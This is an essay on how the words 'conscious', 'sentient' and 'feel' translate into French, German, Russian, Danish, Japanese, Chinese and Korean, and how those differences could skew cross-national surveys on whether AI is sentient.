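# Translating "conscious", "sentient" and "feel" across languages, and what it means for asking the public about machines

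## The English words and how translation can fail

Surveys about artificial intelligence now ask the public whether machines are, or could become, conscious or sentient. Many other languages have a near match for "conscious" but only a rough one for "sentient", so anyone comparing answers across countries must first settle what the English question means.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked American adults, "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?" (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The hard word to translate is "sentient". A translator has to decide whether it refers to pleasure and pain or to any inner experience at all, and then choose between a learned word that few respondents know and a familiar one that means something slightly different. The survey showed respondents a definition, "the capacity to have positive and negative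 experiences, such as happiness and suffering". This settles which sense the researchers wanted, but the translator must now also find words for "experiences", "happiness" and "suffering".

### What the English words mean

"Conscious" has at least four senses. A paramedic who reports that a patient is conscious means that the patient is awake. Someone who is conscious of a draught is aware of a particular thing. People can also be conscious of themselves, as the ones doing the thinking or making the mistake. Philosophers mostly use the word for the felt side of experience, the fact that there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and they call this phenomenal consciousness. (The word goes back to a Latin one for knowing something together with someone else, which is some way from toothache.)

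In its narrow sense, "sentient" means able to feel pleasure, pain or the like, and in its broad sense it means having subjective experience of any kind. The difference often doesn't matter when we talk about animals, since a dog that sees and hears presumably also feels pain. That assumption is less safe for machines. We can at least imagine a system that has visual experiences but never likes or minds any of them, and it would be sentient only in the broad sense. Pain itself also complicates the narrow definition. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report being in pain but are indifferent to it. The paper also quotes a line from *Star Trek: Voyager* in which artificial life forms count as "sentient and responsible for their actions". This use is even looser, close to "being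 a person", and many survey respondents will have first met the word there.

"Feel" can refer to touch and temperature or to emotion. People feel sand under their feet, and they also feel lonely. Someone asked whether a machine can feel may think of either meaning.

Ordinary and less ordinary cases show how far these meanings come apart.

| Case | Awake? | Aware of its surroundings? | Aware of itself? | Felt experience? |
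|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sleeper in a vivid dream | No | Barely | Partly; most dreamers do not know they are dreaming | Yes |
| A patient under general anaesthetic | No | Normally not | Normally not | Normally none, though some patients report dreams |
| A newborn with its eyes open | Yes | Yes | Not in the reflective sense | Very probably, including pain |
| A thermostat | The word does not apply | It registers temperature | No | No, on almost any view |
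| A chatbot | The word does not apply | It processes what the user types | It produces sentences about itself | Disputed |

A nurse would call a dreaming person unconscious and a philosopher would call the same person conscious, and both would be using English correctly. A newborn counts as conscious if the word requires only feeling pain, but not if it requires reflecting on oneself. An engineer may say that a thermostat senses the cold, and people understand that this doesn't mean it feels cold.

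The chatbot's row is the hard one because its most visible accomplishment, fluent talk about itself, bears on self-awareness, while the moral question depends on the last column. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), most experts hold that there is little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. The paper also explains that the choice of word matters outside philosophy because people who call chatbots conscious, and take this to include good and bad experiences, may conclude that chatbots deserve protection from harm. Someone who meant only that the chatbot keeps track of the conversation would not have that reason to protect it.

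Pauketat, Shank and colleagues asked 124 American adults to define "sentience" in their own words, and their definitions included feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 ranked the capacities they associated with the word. Pleasure, pain and moods were prominent, but the list also included self-awareness, free will, human-like intelligence and life. These were small online samples, but they suggest that the public understands "sentience" considerably more broadly than either of the philosophers' senses.

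An experiment by the same team shows how readily people use the wider meaning of "sentient". Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In one version, Corion was independent and chose its own goals; when a cool breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on and started reading about wind and heat. In the other, it stayed off until somebody switched it on. Readers of the first version rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, although the description was about independence, not feeling. Part of that rise may be reasonable, because the rating averaged several items, including the capacity "to feel pain" and "to perceive with their senses", and a machine that reacts to a breeze must have some sort of sensor. But the score then combines the kind of sensing a thermostat does with the kind of pain a newborn feels, and the English word "sentient" has the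 same ambiguity.

### How words in two languages can fail to match

The word "conscious" is polysemous, meaning that it has several related senses, such as "awake" and "aware". English speakers can usually tell from context which sense is meant. In "the patient is conscious", for example, it means "awake". A one-line survey question gives much less context, so respondents have to choose a sense themselves.

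Polysemy causes problems for translators when the closest word in the other language has a different set of senses, as it often does. Italian *sentire*, for example, means both "feel" and "hear". This is called colexification, the use of one word for two meanings that another language separates. The term describes only the pattern and doesn't imply that Italians think of hearing and feeling as one thing, which they presumably don't. But an Italian question about whether a machine can *sentire* would need further wording to make clear that detecting sound is not enough.

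A translation is usually a partial equivalent, meaning that it matches only some senses of the original or adds senses of its own. German *Geist*, a standard translation of "mind", works well for the intellect but also means "spirit" and "ghost". If a survey asks whether a machine has *Geist*, some respondents may think of religion, which the English question would suggest less directly.

A language has a lexical gap when it has no established word for a meaning that another language expresses with one. English has such gaps too. For example, the German verb *gönnen* means, roughly, to be glad that somebody else has something good. English speakers can feel this, but they need a phrase to express it.

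Translators can fill a gap with a phrase, borrow the foreign word, or translate its parts one by one to make a new word, called a loan translation. German *Mitleid*, from *mit* ("with") and *Leid* ("suffering"), is a loan translation of Latin *compassio*. Its parts match the Latin, but today it often means pity rather than compassion. A new loan translation for "sentience" would have no history of use, so respondents who had never seen it could only guess its meaning from its parts.

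### What AIMS asked and what Americans answered

The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit research organisation, began the AIMS survey in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) presents the early results as the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI. The survey's questions are mainly about sentience in the narrow sense, and its respondents are adults in the United States.

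*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compares a first wave of 1,232 people, surveyed at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, with a second wave of 1,169 people, surveyed in April and May 2023. Of 93 measures, nine changed by a statistically significant amount. For instance, respondents in the second wave felt more threatened by AI and were more willing to attribute analytical thought to existing systems. The ChatGPT question comes from a supplement, given to a separate sample of 1,099 people in the middle of 2023. According to Sentience Institute's press release *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20% thought some AIs were already sentient.

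Twice as many people believed that a sentient AI existed somewhere as believed that ChatGPT was sentient. The wording may partly explain the gap. The general question was about "robots/AIs", which the survey defined broadly as "intelligent entities built by humans", with robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs as examples. A respondent could doubt that ChatGPT was sentient and still suppose that a laboratory had a more impressive system that was.

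The latest published results come from the wave of November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of a representative sample of 1,099 adults believed that sentient AIs existed, 45% did not, and 38% were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI was possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure. The 2023 surveys had margins of error of about three points, so the change from 20% to 17% in those who believed sentient AIs existed is too small to count as a decline. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and a supplement that the Sentience Institute ran in 2025, but gives no figures from either.

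The 38% can include both people who are unsure whether machines feel anything and people who are unsure what "sentient" means even after reading the definition, since both tick the same box. If a translated survey uses a rarer word, the second group could well grow, and a careless reader would mistake the result for open-mindedness about machines.

In the same wave, answers also differed between two groups of Americans who read the same English questions. Alongside the representative sample, the researchers surveyed 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the Prolific sample, 11% said that sentient AIs existed, 64% said they did not, and 25% were unsure. This group was better educated and more familiar with AI, though demographic differences did not reliably account for the gaps in attitudes the researchers analysed. Since two groups of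 Americans can differ by six points on the same wording, a gap of that size between, say, Americans and Japanese would be weak evidence about Japan or the Japanese language.

AIMS also asks about particular mental capacities, and these items have their own translation problems. The 2023 supplement asked separately how far current language models were capable of "experiencing emotions" and of "having feelings". In a language with one everyday noun for both, a translator would ask the same question twice. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis used factor analysis, which groups items by how their answers vary, to see which of 14 such capacities people tended to attribute together. Feelings and emotions formed their own cluster. Self-awareness was tied about equally to a cluster around reasoning and getting on with humans and to one around having goals and seeking power, and more weakly to feeling. Even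 among English speakers, then, a question about self-awareness is a poor substitute for one about feeling, and a translator who chose a word meaning "self-aware" because it was the closest available would change what the question measures.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used a different key term, "subjective experience", in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024, along with 582 AI researchers. Their definition included perceiving, such as seeing or hearing, as well as feeling pleasure and pain. They defined consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, and sentience as the capacity for subjective experience that is positive or negative. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) makes almost the same distinction in its questions to language models about themselves. Before giving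 any definition, Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents which of eight listed capacities a given word requires. Some respondents saw "consciousness" and others saw "sentience" or "agency", all with the same list. This is a sensible precaution that would be worth repeating in every language of an international survey.

The median member of the public in that study put the chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed at 5%. By contrast, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* cites two surveys, from 2024 and 2025, in which a majority of participants called ChatGPT conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience. In AIMS, only 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient. These majority and minority views could both be consistent, since a person may grant a system some inner experience and deny that it suffers. But the surveys also differ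 in their samples and dates, and a yes-or-no answer differs from an estimate of probability, so these figures can't show how much of the gap is due to the words.

Specialists do not always distinguish between the words. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, made headlines with claims about one of the company's language models. The Sentience Institute's press release describes the episode as being about "sentient" AI, while Dreksler and colleagues describe it as a claim about "subjective experience".

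### Different beliefs or different words

Suppose people in two countries have the same opinions about ChatGPT. In each country, 10% think it can suffer, and another 25% think it perceives things but cannot suffer. The survey in the first country uses a word that covers only the capacity for pleasure and pain, so 10% say yes. In the second country, the best available word also covers perception, so 35% say yes. A newspaper would report that people in the second country were more than three times as likely to believe that machines are sentient.

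A broad translation can also hide a real difference. Suppose people in the second country are more sceptical, with 2% believing that ChatGPT can suffer and another 8% believing that it only perceives. The broad word would then yield 10%, the same as in the first country, where the share who believe ChatGPT can suffer is five times as high.

Survey researchers cannot tell from the percentages alone which of these situations has occurred. They also need evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the question relates to the underlying belief in the same way in each country, and they need to know what the words on the two questionnaires mean to readers.

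## Consciousness and conscience in European languages

In English, asking whether a machine has a conscience means asking whether it cares about right and wrong, which is different from asking whether it has consciousness. French and Italian speakers use one noun for both, *conscience* and *coscienza* respectively, while Germans, Russians and Danes use two. The reasons go back to the Latin word *conscientia* and the trouble philosophers and one translator had with it around 1700.

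### From shared knowledge to private awareness

Latin *conscientia* joins *con-* ("with") to *scientia* ("knowledge"). It could mean knowing something together with somebody else, as accomplices do. It could also mean a secret, which the French philosopher Étienne Balibar explains in *Identity and difference* (1998) as knowledge that people share only with themselves. This sense is close to the idea of an inner witness to one's own actions.

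English speakers borrowed "conscience" from Old French around 1200, in the moral sense. "Conscious" arrived only about 1600, according to the online etymological dictionary Etymonline's Chinese page *conscious 的詞源*. The word does not occur in Shakespeare. *The confused conceptions of consciousness*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, explains that people first used it to mean "privy to", so one could be conscious to a murder. People could also be conscious of a fact "to" another person, or to themselves if they kept it secret.

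In *yishi, duh, um in zavest*, Kathleen Wilkes gives two early examples of the word "conscious" and uses this history to question whether psychology needs the concept. In a sermon of 1620, Archbishop James Ussher spoke of being conscious to himself of his great weakness. In 1651, though, Thomas Hobbes still explained the word as describing two or more people who know the same fact together, and he regarded its use for a person's own secret thoughts as a metaphor. The metaphorical use prevailed, and by the middle of the century speakers could drop "to another" and "to myself" and simply be conscious of something.

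Etymonline dates the meaning "awake" to 1837, more than two centuries after Ussher's use of the word. This is the paramedic's meaning, and it now seems the plainest.

The noun "consciousness" became a philosophical term through the Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth, who used it in a book of 1678. Before Cudworth, English writers had used the noun mainly as a synonym for "conscience", according to the Ukrainian translator Andrii Vakhtel (2015) in *Стаття Арона Ґурвіча «On the Intentionality of Consciousness»*. Vakhtel adds that Cudworth modelled his term on *synaisthesis*, a Greek word used by the ancient philosopher Plotinus that means roughly "perceiving with". If he is right, the English noun has a Latin root meaning "know" but was modelled on a Greek word for perceiving.

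John Locke made the word "consciousness" famous. Balibar noticed that it does not appear in the drafts of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* from the early 1670s. It appears in a journal note of February 1682 in which Locke discusses Cudworth's book, and throughout the first edition of the *Essay* in 1690. Locke defined it as the perception of what passes in a person's own mind.

In 1641, René Descartes had already defined thought, in Latin, as everything in us of which we are immediately *conscius*, or aware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010) starts the modern history there, though it notes that the scholar Boris Hennig thinks Descartes was not using the word in a new way. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that a child in the womb has the power of thought but is not aware of it. Descartes answered that the child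 is aware of its thoughts but forgets them. In later letters he added that an infant's thoughts are direct, without the reflection by which an adult notices having a new sensation. They were arguing about whether a creature can be conscious without knowing that it is, a question that is hard to avoid when the word for "conscious" contains the word for "knowledge".

Even in English, "conscience" and "consciousness" took a while to separate. Two translators published English versions of the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche in 1694 and 1695. One used both words for Malebranche's *conscience*; the other used only "conscience". A 1727 English edition of the moral philosopher Richard Cumberland contained three definitions of "consciousness": knowing one's thoughts to be one's own, simple sensation, and "the Power of Self-motion". The last meaning is obsolete, but the Americans who gave higher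 sentience ratings to an AI assistant that switched itself on may have had a similar idea.

### Coste's hyphen

Pierre Coste, a French Protestant exile, published a French translation of Locke's *Essay* in 1700. Coste had lived in the same house as Locke, so he could find out what Locke meant by "consciousness", but he had no French word for it.

In a doctoral thesis on the translation, Poggi lists eight renderings Coste tried for the noun "consciousness", including *sentiment*, *connoissance* ("knowledge") and *conviction intérieure*, and about fifteen for "to be conscious". None of them fits every passage. Where Locke asks whether a man can think without being conscious of it, Coste asks whether he can think without being "convinced" of it within himself. But Coste needs the same French word a few pages away, where Locke says that people who sleep without dreaming can never be convinced,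 in the sense of persuaded by argument, that their thoughts were busy all night. *Sentiment* was also ambiguous, since it could mean a sensation, an opinion or an awareness.

Coste could translate "consciousness" in various ways until the chapter on personal identity. Locke argues there that a person extends as far back as their consciousness does, so if I am conscious of having done something, I am the one who did it. The argument works only if "consciousness" means the same thing each time, and alternating between *conviction* and *sentiment* (feeling) would destroy it. In a footnote, Coste wrote that French had only these two words for the idea, that they often expressed it "fort imparfaitement" (very imperfectly), and that he feared Locke's reasoning would be lost if he used *sentiment*. So he printed *con-science*, in italics and with a hyphen, to make readers look at the parts of the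 word and forget its usual meaning.

He also wanted a precedent. The first edition cites a Geneva Bible in which some people eat meat offered to idols "avec conscience de l'Idole". This was a poor choice because, as Poggi remarks, the Greek word in that verse has more to do with moral conviction. In the 1729 edition Coste instead cited Malebranche, who had treated *conscience* and *sentiment intérieur* ("inner feeling") as synonyms. This was a better precedent, but Malebranche thought that inner feeling gives us only a confused knowledge of the soul, while for Locke consciousness is immediate and clear. Locke had met the same difficulty when he wrote about Malebranche in English. He could translate *conscience* well enough as "consciousness", but Balibar finds that he had no equivalent for *sentiment intérieur*.

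Coste's long hesitation is a little odd, since some French followers of Descartes had already used *conscience* for awareness of one's own thoughts, as Louis de La Forge did in 1666 and Pierre-Sylvain Régis in 1690. Poggi suggests that the word seemed to Coste too closely tied to Descartes's doctrine of a thinking substance, which Locke's "consciousness" does not assume. That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that most readers of *conscience* would have thought of morals. The French Academy's dictionary of 1694 defined it as an inner light or feeling by which we bear witness to ourselves of the good and evil we do. The hyphen makes most sense as a warning against that reading.

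French readers accepted the new meaning without the hyphen. By 1753 the French *Encyclopédie* was treating the psychological and the moral *conscience* in the same article. In the twentieth century the philosopher Jacques Derrida wrote *con-science* again. Under *Gewissen*, the Dictionary of Untranslatables (2014), a reference work on philosophical words that resist translation, connects this spelling with Coste. Its entry on "Consciousness", by Balibar, is thirteen pages long. According to a review in Rain Taxi, an American book magazine, a long sidebar tells Coste's story.

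French uses one word, "conscience", for both consciousness and conscience, a pattern linguists call colexification. Its translators and philosophers noticed the difference between the two meanings early, and their writings show that they worried about it a good deal.

### German, Slavic and Scandinavian pairs

German *Gewissen*, moral conscience, is an old loan translation of *conscientia*, with *ge-* for "with" and *wissen* for "know". By the seventeenth century Germans also used *sich bewusst sein* to mean being conscious of something. Christian Wolff brought the noun *Bewusstsein* into philosophy. He needed German terms because he wrote textbooks in German when philosophers mostly used Latin. His book on metaphysics came out in late 1719 but was dated 1720 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Christian Wolff*).

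Wolff tied consciousness to telling things apart. Udo Thiel's *Physiologische Psychologie des Selbstbewusstseins zwischen Wolff und Kant* (2014) describes how the idea survived later in the eighteenth century, in the view that nobody can be self-conscious without being able to distinguish among perceptions. This requirement concerns the intellect and leaves open whether distinguishing things feels like anything. A machine that sorts photographs would have been a difficult case for Wolff, because it tells things apart but may feel nothing.

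Today *Bewusstsein* is an everyday word. A patient who is awake is *bei Bewusstsein*, or *bei Besinnung*. *Besinnung* also means reflection, and somebody who comes *zur Besinnung* has either woken from a faint or seen reason. *Selbstbewusstsein* is harder to translate. In philosophy it means self-consciousness, but in ordinary German it usually means self-confidence. English "self-conscious" usually means embarrassed, so a literal translation can wrongly describe a shy person as confident. If a German survey asked whether a chatbot has *Selbstbewusstsein*, respondents might say yes because the chatbot sounds confident.

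Russian has *soznanie* for consciousness and *sovest'* for conscience. Each joins *so-* ("with") to a root for knowing. Their meanings have only partly diverged. The related verb *soznat'sya* means to confess, and the adjective *soznatel'nyi* can describe a responsible, public-spirited citizen. Slovene has a similar pair, *zavest* and *vest*, and Ukrainian has *svidomist'* and *sovist'*.

Vakhtel complains that Ukrainian translators often use *svidomist'* ("consciousness") for "mind" as well, including in the usual name for the philosophy of mind and in most of a 2003 translation of David Hume. This is a mistake in Hume, for whom consciousness is something a mind has. It would matter more in a survey. Many people who doubt that a chatbot is conscious might still grant it a mind of some sort, and a respondent used to the broad meaning of *svidomist'* could therefore say yes when asked whether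 a chatbot has it. This is conjecture, but it points to an ambiguity unrelated to morals.

Danish *bevidsthed* ("consciousness") contains the verb *vide*, "to know". Its modern sense apparently dates only from the nineteenth century, after German philosophers had made the topic fashionable. The word for conscience is *samvittighed*, literally "with-knowing", although *vittighed* alone now means "joke". Danish speakers do not think of jokes when they hear *samvittighed*, just as English speakers do not think of "knowing together" when they hear "conscious". Etymology explains how the words came to be divided as they are, but respondents understand them according to present usage.

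The table gives the usual expressions.

| Language | Awake | Aware of something | Self-awareness | Felt experience | Moral conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | conscious | conscious of, aware of | self-awareness, self-consciousness | consciousness | conscience |
| French | conscient | conscient de | conscience de soi | conscience | conscience |
| Italian | cosciente | consapevole di, cosciente di | autocoscienza | coscienza | coscienza |
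| German | bei Bewusstsein, bei Besinnung | sich (einer Sache) bewusst | Selbstbewusstsein (also self-confidence) | Bewusstsein | Gewissen |
| Russian | v soznanii | soznavat', osoznavat' (verbs) | samosoznanie | soznanie | sovest' |
| Danish | ved bevidsthed | bevidst om | selvbevidsthed | bevidsthed | samvittighed |

The entries under "felt experience" are the least certain, because they are the words philosophers use, and most people rarely need a noun for the fact that tasting coffee feels like something. German also has *Empfindung* and *Erlebnis*, which are closer in meaning to "sensation" and "lived experience". In all six languages, the word for felt experience is also the general word for consciousness.

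### Four cases

German, Russian and French speakers can say that someone has fainted without seeming to say that the person lacks a conscience. German uses *bewusstlos* for "unconscious" and *gewissenlos* for "unscrupulous". Russian uses *bez soznaniya* for someone who has fainted and *bez sovesti* for someone who has cheated a friend. The French usually say that someone has lost *connaissance*, "knowledge", or *conscience*, and listeners do not take the latter to mean a loss of moral sense. The adjective *inconscient* is more ambiguous because it also means "reckless", so it can describe a driver who is wide awake but overtakes on a blind bend.

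A guilty person has a bad *Gewissen* in German, *sovest'* in Russian or *samvittighed* in Danish, and a *mauvaise conscience* in French. The French noun can also mean "consciousness", but *mauvaise* ("bad") shows that the moral sense is meant. The two ideas are separate, because a thief who falls asleep is no longer conscious in the sense of being awake but still has a conscience. German nevertheless connects them in *schuldbewusst*, "conscious of guilt", which can describe the look of a child caught with the biscuits.

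If a French biologist asks whether a wasp has *une conscience*, listeners will rule out the moral sense of the word because it is so implausible for an insect. They may not agree on what the word means instead. Some will think the biologist is asking whether the wasp feels anything, and others whether it knows that it exists. People have long disagreed in the same way about the child in the womb. German *Bewusstsein* and Danish *bevidsthed* are just as ambiguous between these two meanings.

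The moral reading makes sense for a chatbot, though not for the wasp, because chatbots refuse requests, apologise and give advice about right and wrong. An English speaker can ask whether a chatbot has consciousness and, separately, whether it has a conscience, and a German speaker can do the same with *Bewusstsein* and *Gewissen*. A French speaker asking the second question has to say *conscience morale* or rely on context, because *conscience* can mean either.

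### "L'IA a-t-elle une conscience ?"

The French question "Does AI have a *conscience*?" can therefore be a moral one. No study seems to have tested whether many people would take it that way.

There is a decent case for not worrying about the two meanings of *conscience*. French speakers use the word every day without confusion, and the moral meaning often appears in set phrases such as *mauvaise conscience* (a guilty conscience) or *cas de conscience* (a moral dilemma). French schools also teach the distinction. Kartable's *La conscience*, an online course for French pupils, begins by separating psychological from moral *conscience*. Someone who has just read an article about whether machines have inner lives will presumably understand the word in its psychological sense when a survey question uses it.

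Survey respondents who have just answered five questions about whether AI is dangerous or fair are more likely to read the French word *conscience* in its moral sense. A proverbial line from Rabelais, the sixteenth-century writer, also favours that reading: science without *conscience* is but the ruin of the soul. According to a text on good and bad conscience from the Oratoire du Louvre, a Protestant church in Paris, the line mainly means that science must be subject to a moral authority. The text also mentions the *clause de conscience*, the legal right to refuse to take part in something on moral grounds. A question that puts a new technology next to the word *conscience* could easily bring all this to mind. Pollsters can't correct for this by guessing, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. A respondent thinking of morals might answer no because a machine has no scruples,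 or yes because a chatbot refused to write a threatening letter.

Rewording helps to some extent. *L'IA est-elle consciente ?* ("Is AI conscious?") is probably the better question, though also untested, because the adjective does not normally mean "having moral principles". The adjective still hints at responsibility as well as knowledge, since, according to Kartable, French people say they are *conscient* of something when they know the risks or consequences of what they are doing. The question also leaves respondents to choose between awareness and felt experience, as the English and German questions do.

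Switzerland would be a convenient place to test how much the noun affects people's answers, because its French, Italian and German speakers live under one government and can use the same chatbots. A pollster could ask each group a question using the noun alone, then separate questions about consciousness and conscience that explain each meaning.

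## Ishiki, yishi and related words in East Asia

Japanese, Chinese and Korean have separate words for moral conscience and consciousness, so they avoid the French difficulty with *conscience*. The words for moral conscience, *ryōshin*, *liangxin* and *yangsim*, all come from two characters meaning "good heart". Japanese *ishiki*, Chinese *yishi* and Korean *uisik*, the words for consciousness, are pronunciations of the same compound, 意識 (意识 in the simplified characters of mainland China). A pollster could therefore print almost the same question in Tokyo and Beijing, but people in the two cities use the word for consciousness differently.

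### A Buddhist word reused

The modern Chinese word for consciousness, 意識 (*yishi*), combines 意 (*yi*), which stands for thought, meaning or intention, with 識 (*shi*), which stands for knowing or recognising. According to the Chinese philosopher Qiu Renzong, whose unpublished paper Wilkes summarises, the two characters originally meant nearly the same thing, knowing and remembering. Wilkes admits to knowing almost no Chinese and relied on Qiu and other native speakers. Qiu adds that in ancient Chinese *yi* was closer to tacit knowledge, the kind people have without putting it into words. That is close to knowing something without being conscious of it. In an old collection of texts on ritual, for example, King Wu asks whether the way two legendary emperors governed exists in *yi* or can be seen.

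Chinese Buddhists used the compound 意識 to translate Sanskrit *mano-vijñāna*, "mental consciousness", a meaning that Jisho, an online Japanese dictionary, still lists. The traditional Buddhist analysis has six kinds of consciousness. The eye, ear, nose, tongue and body have one each, and the sixth, *mano-vijñāna*, deals with thoughts and memories and makes sense of what the other five supply. Here the pain of a toothache belongs to the consciousness of the body, while dread of the dentist belongs to mental consciousness. English "consciousness" covers both, so when translators used 意識 for it, they had to widen the term's meaning to include bodily sensations such as pain.

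Japanese scholars adopted *ishiki* for "consciousness" in the Meiji era, which began in 1868, when they were rapidly translating Western philosophy and psychology. Nishi Amane, who also coined the Japanese word for philosophy, translated "self-consciousness" as *jikaku ishiki* in 1873, as Uehara Mayuko notes in *The Conceptualization and Translation of Jikaku and Jiko in Nishida Kitarō*. He also spelled out the English word in Japanese syllables, perhaps because he doubted that the translation would be enough. His translation shows that *ishiki* could stand for the Western term by 1873.

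The modern sense probably reached Chinese and Korean from Japan around 1900, along with many other Japanese translations of Western terms. Thousands of Chinese students went to Japan in those years, and Korea came under Japanese rule in 1910. The route can't be proved from the characters alone, because Buddhists in China and Korea had known the compound for more than a thousand years, and a translator in Shanghai or Seoul could have found it where Nishi did. The essay *意识的起源、本质和属性* ("The origin, nature and attributes of *yishi*") derives the word *yishi* from Latin, which is wrong about the history of the two characters but a fair account of where their modern meaning came from.

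Korean *uisik* has much the same range of meaning as *ishiki*. People lose *uisik* when they faint, and the verb *uisikhada* means to be conscious of something. In the alphabet Koreans normally use, *uisik* is spelled the same as an unrelated word for "ceremony". Few people would confuse the two in a survey question about AI, so this ambiguity is harmless.

### Ishiki and jikaku in Japanese

When Japanese journalists describe an accident victim as *ishiki fumei*, literally "*ishiki* unclear", they mean that the person is unconscious. *Ishiki* here means being awake and responsive, as "conscious" does when a paramedic uses it.

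The verb *ishiki suru* means to be mindful of something or have it in view. Jisho's example is a dish seasoned with the *esprit* of Paris in mind. A teenager who starts to *ishiki suru* a classmate is probably in love. People can also tell a chatbot to write *dokusha o ishiki shite*, "with the reader in mind", and it will pick simpler words. They can give that instruction without believing that the chatbot feels anything, so a survey question built on the verb would draw yes answers that don't show a belief in machine feeling.

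In compounds, *ishiki* often refers to social attitudes. *Kiki ishiki* is a sense of crisis, and *mondai ishiki* is an alertness to problems. Someone with "high *ishiki*" is keen on self-improvement, though the phrase is often slightly mocking. An opinion poll is an *ishiki chōsa*, a survey of *ishiki*. Most readers would therefore expect an *AI ishiki chōsa* to ask about their own attitudes to AI rather than the machine's inner life.

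The plain question *AI ni ishiki wa aru ka?* ("Does AI have *ishiki*?") avoids most of these readings, since it contains neither the verb nor a compound, and the sense used for fainting doesn't apply to a chatbot. But Japanese respondents, like English speakers, still have to decide whether the question is about awareness or feeling.

Japanese also has the word *jikaku* (自覚) for self-awareness, from "self" and "awake". A Buddhist dictionary that Uehara cites defines it as awakening oneself and as opening one's eyes to the truth. The philosopher Nishida Kitarō used it for "self-consciousness" in writings from 1904 to 1906, when he was practising Zen meditation. In one of them he described *jiko no ishiki*, "consciousness of the self", as a kind of feeling that accompanies the unity of a person's mental life. He reserved *jikaku* for something people attain fully only once they have developed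 a will and the ability to draw their experiences together. On that view, an infant could have the feeling without full *jikaku*. Descartes reached a similar conclusion in his argument about the child in the womb.

*Jikaku* is still an awkward translation because of its Buddhist background. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, awakened people have gone beyond the division between self and non-self, whereas self-consciousness in the Western sense seems to need a self to be conscious of. By 1917 Nishida was warning readers that he did not mean what psychologists called *jikaku*. He was thinking partly of an example from the American philosopher Josiah Royce, in which someone in England tries to draw a perfect map of England. The map would have to include itself and the person drawing it, and so on without end. Uehara lists four French translations of *jikaku*, from *conscience de soi* to *éveil à soi* ("awakening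 to oneself"), and prefers to leave the word in Japanese.

Outside philosophy, *jikaku* commonly means being aware of one's position and the duties that go with it. A politician who falls asleep during a debate, for example, lacks *jikaku* as a politician. In Chinese the same characters are read *zijue* and often mean "of one's own accord". *马克思主义基本原理概论教案* (2018), a lesson plan from the Marxism teaching section at Nanjing Forestry University, includes a heading about studying and applying Marxism *zijue*, roughly "without waiting to be told". If a survey used either word for "self-aware", a machine might qualify by being conscientious. Corion, the imaginary assistant that switched itself on to read about wind, would probably qualify.

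### Three meanings of yishi

Qiu distinguished three modern uses of *yishi*. In philosophy, it is the opposite of matter and covers everything mental, including sensation, concepts, inference, emotion, will and personality. In psychology, it can mean the highest level of mental development, which depends on language and which, on this view, only humans reach. It can also simply mean awareness, such as becoming aware of a mistake. We can call these uses "everything mental", "the human level" and "awareness".

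Wilkes found that none of the three matches "conscious" well. "Everything mental" is too wide, since it includes much that people need not be conscious of, such as their personalities. Qiu believed that this broad use was fairly recent. "The human level" is too narrow, because most English speakers would call a dog in pain conscious although it has no language. "Awareness" matches only one use of the English word. Qiu's list also omits wakefulness, which *yishi* can certainly mean. *意识与脑内的信息处理* (2000) ("*Yishi* and information processing in the brain"), an article in a Chinese science journal, begins by observing that people have *yishi* when they are awake.

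The three uses give different answers in simple cases.

| Use of *yishi* | A dog with a thorn in its paw | A newborn | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything mental | Yes, since it feels the thorn | Yes | Disputed |
| The human level | No | Not yet | It uses language but is not human |
| Awareness | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Psychologists who used *yishi* for "the human level" could treat having language and being human as one requirement, because nothing met either without the other. Chatbots would have puzzled them by producing fluent language without a childhood, a body or a human brain. Anyone who uses *yishi* in this way now has to decide whether having language or being human is what matters.

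The same use appears in Spirkin's *Dialectical Materialism*, a Soviet account of Marxist philosophy, which calls consciousness the highest level of human mental activity. Chinese universities relied heavily on Soviet textbooks in the 1950s, so the use may well have come from them.

Chinese has narrower words for particular kinds of awareness and feeling. *Juezhi* (觉知) means awareness or noticing and is rather bookish. *Ganjue* (感觉) is sensation, for example of cold or pressure, but people also use it for an impression, such as a guess that it will rain. *Ganshou* (感受) is how an experience affects the person who has it. A reporter who asks a marathon winner about their *ganshou* wants to know what winning was like.

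An engineer might loosely say that a robot with pressure sensors has *ganjue*, and a chatbot that follows a change of subject shows a limited kind of *juezhi*. *Ganshou* comes closest to what philosophers mean by phenomenal consciousness, but the match is only partial because it can also mean someone's thoughts about an event. For example, a user who gives a chatbot a novel and asks for its *ganshou* will get a few paragraphs of comments on the book.

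The next table gives the usual expressions in the three languages.

| Language | Awake | Aware of something | Self-awareness | Felt experience | Moral conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | ishiki ga aru | ishiki suru | jiko ishiki, jikaku | ishiki | ryōshin |
| Chinese | you yishi, qingxing | yishi dao, juezhi | ziwo yishi | yishi, ganshou | liangxin |
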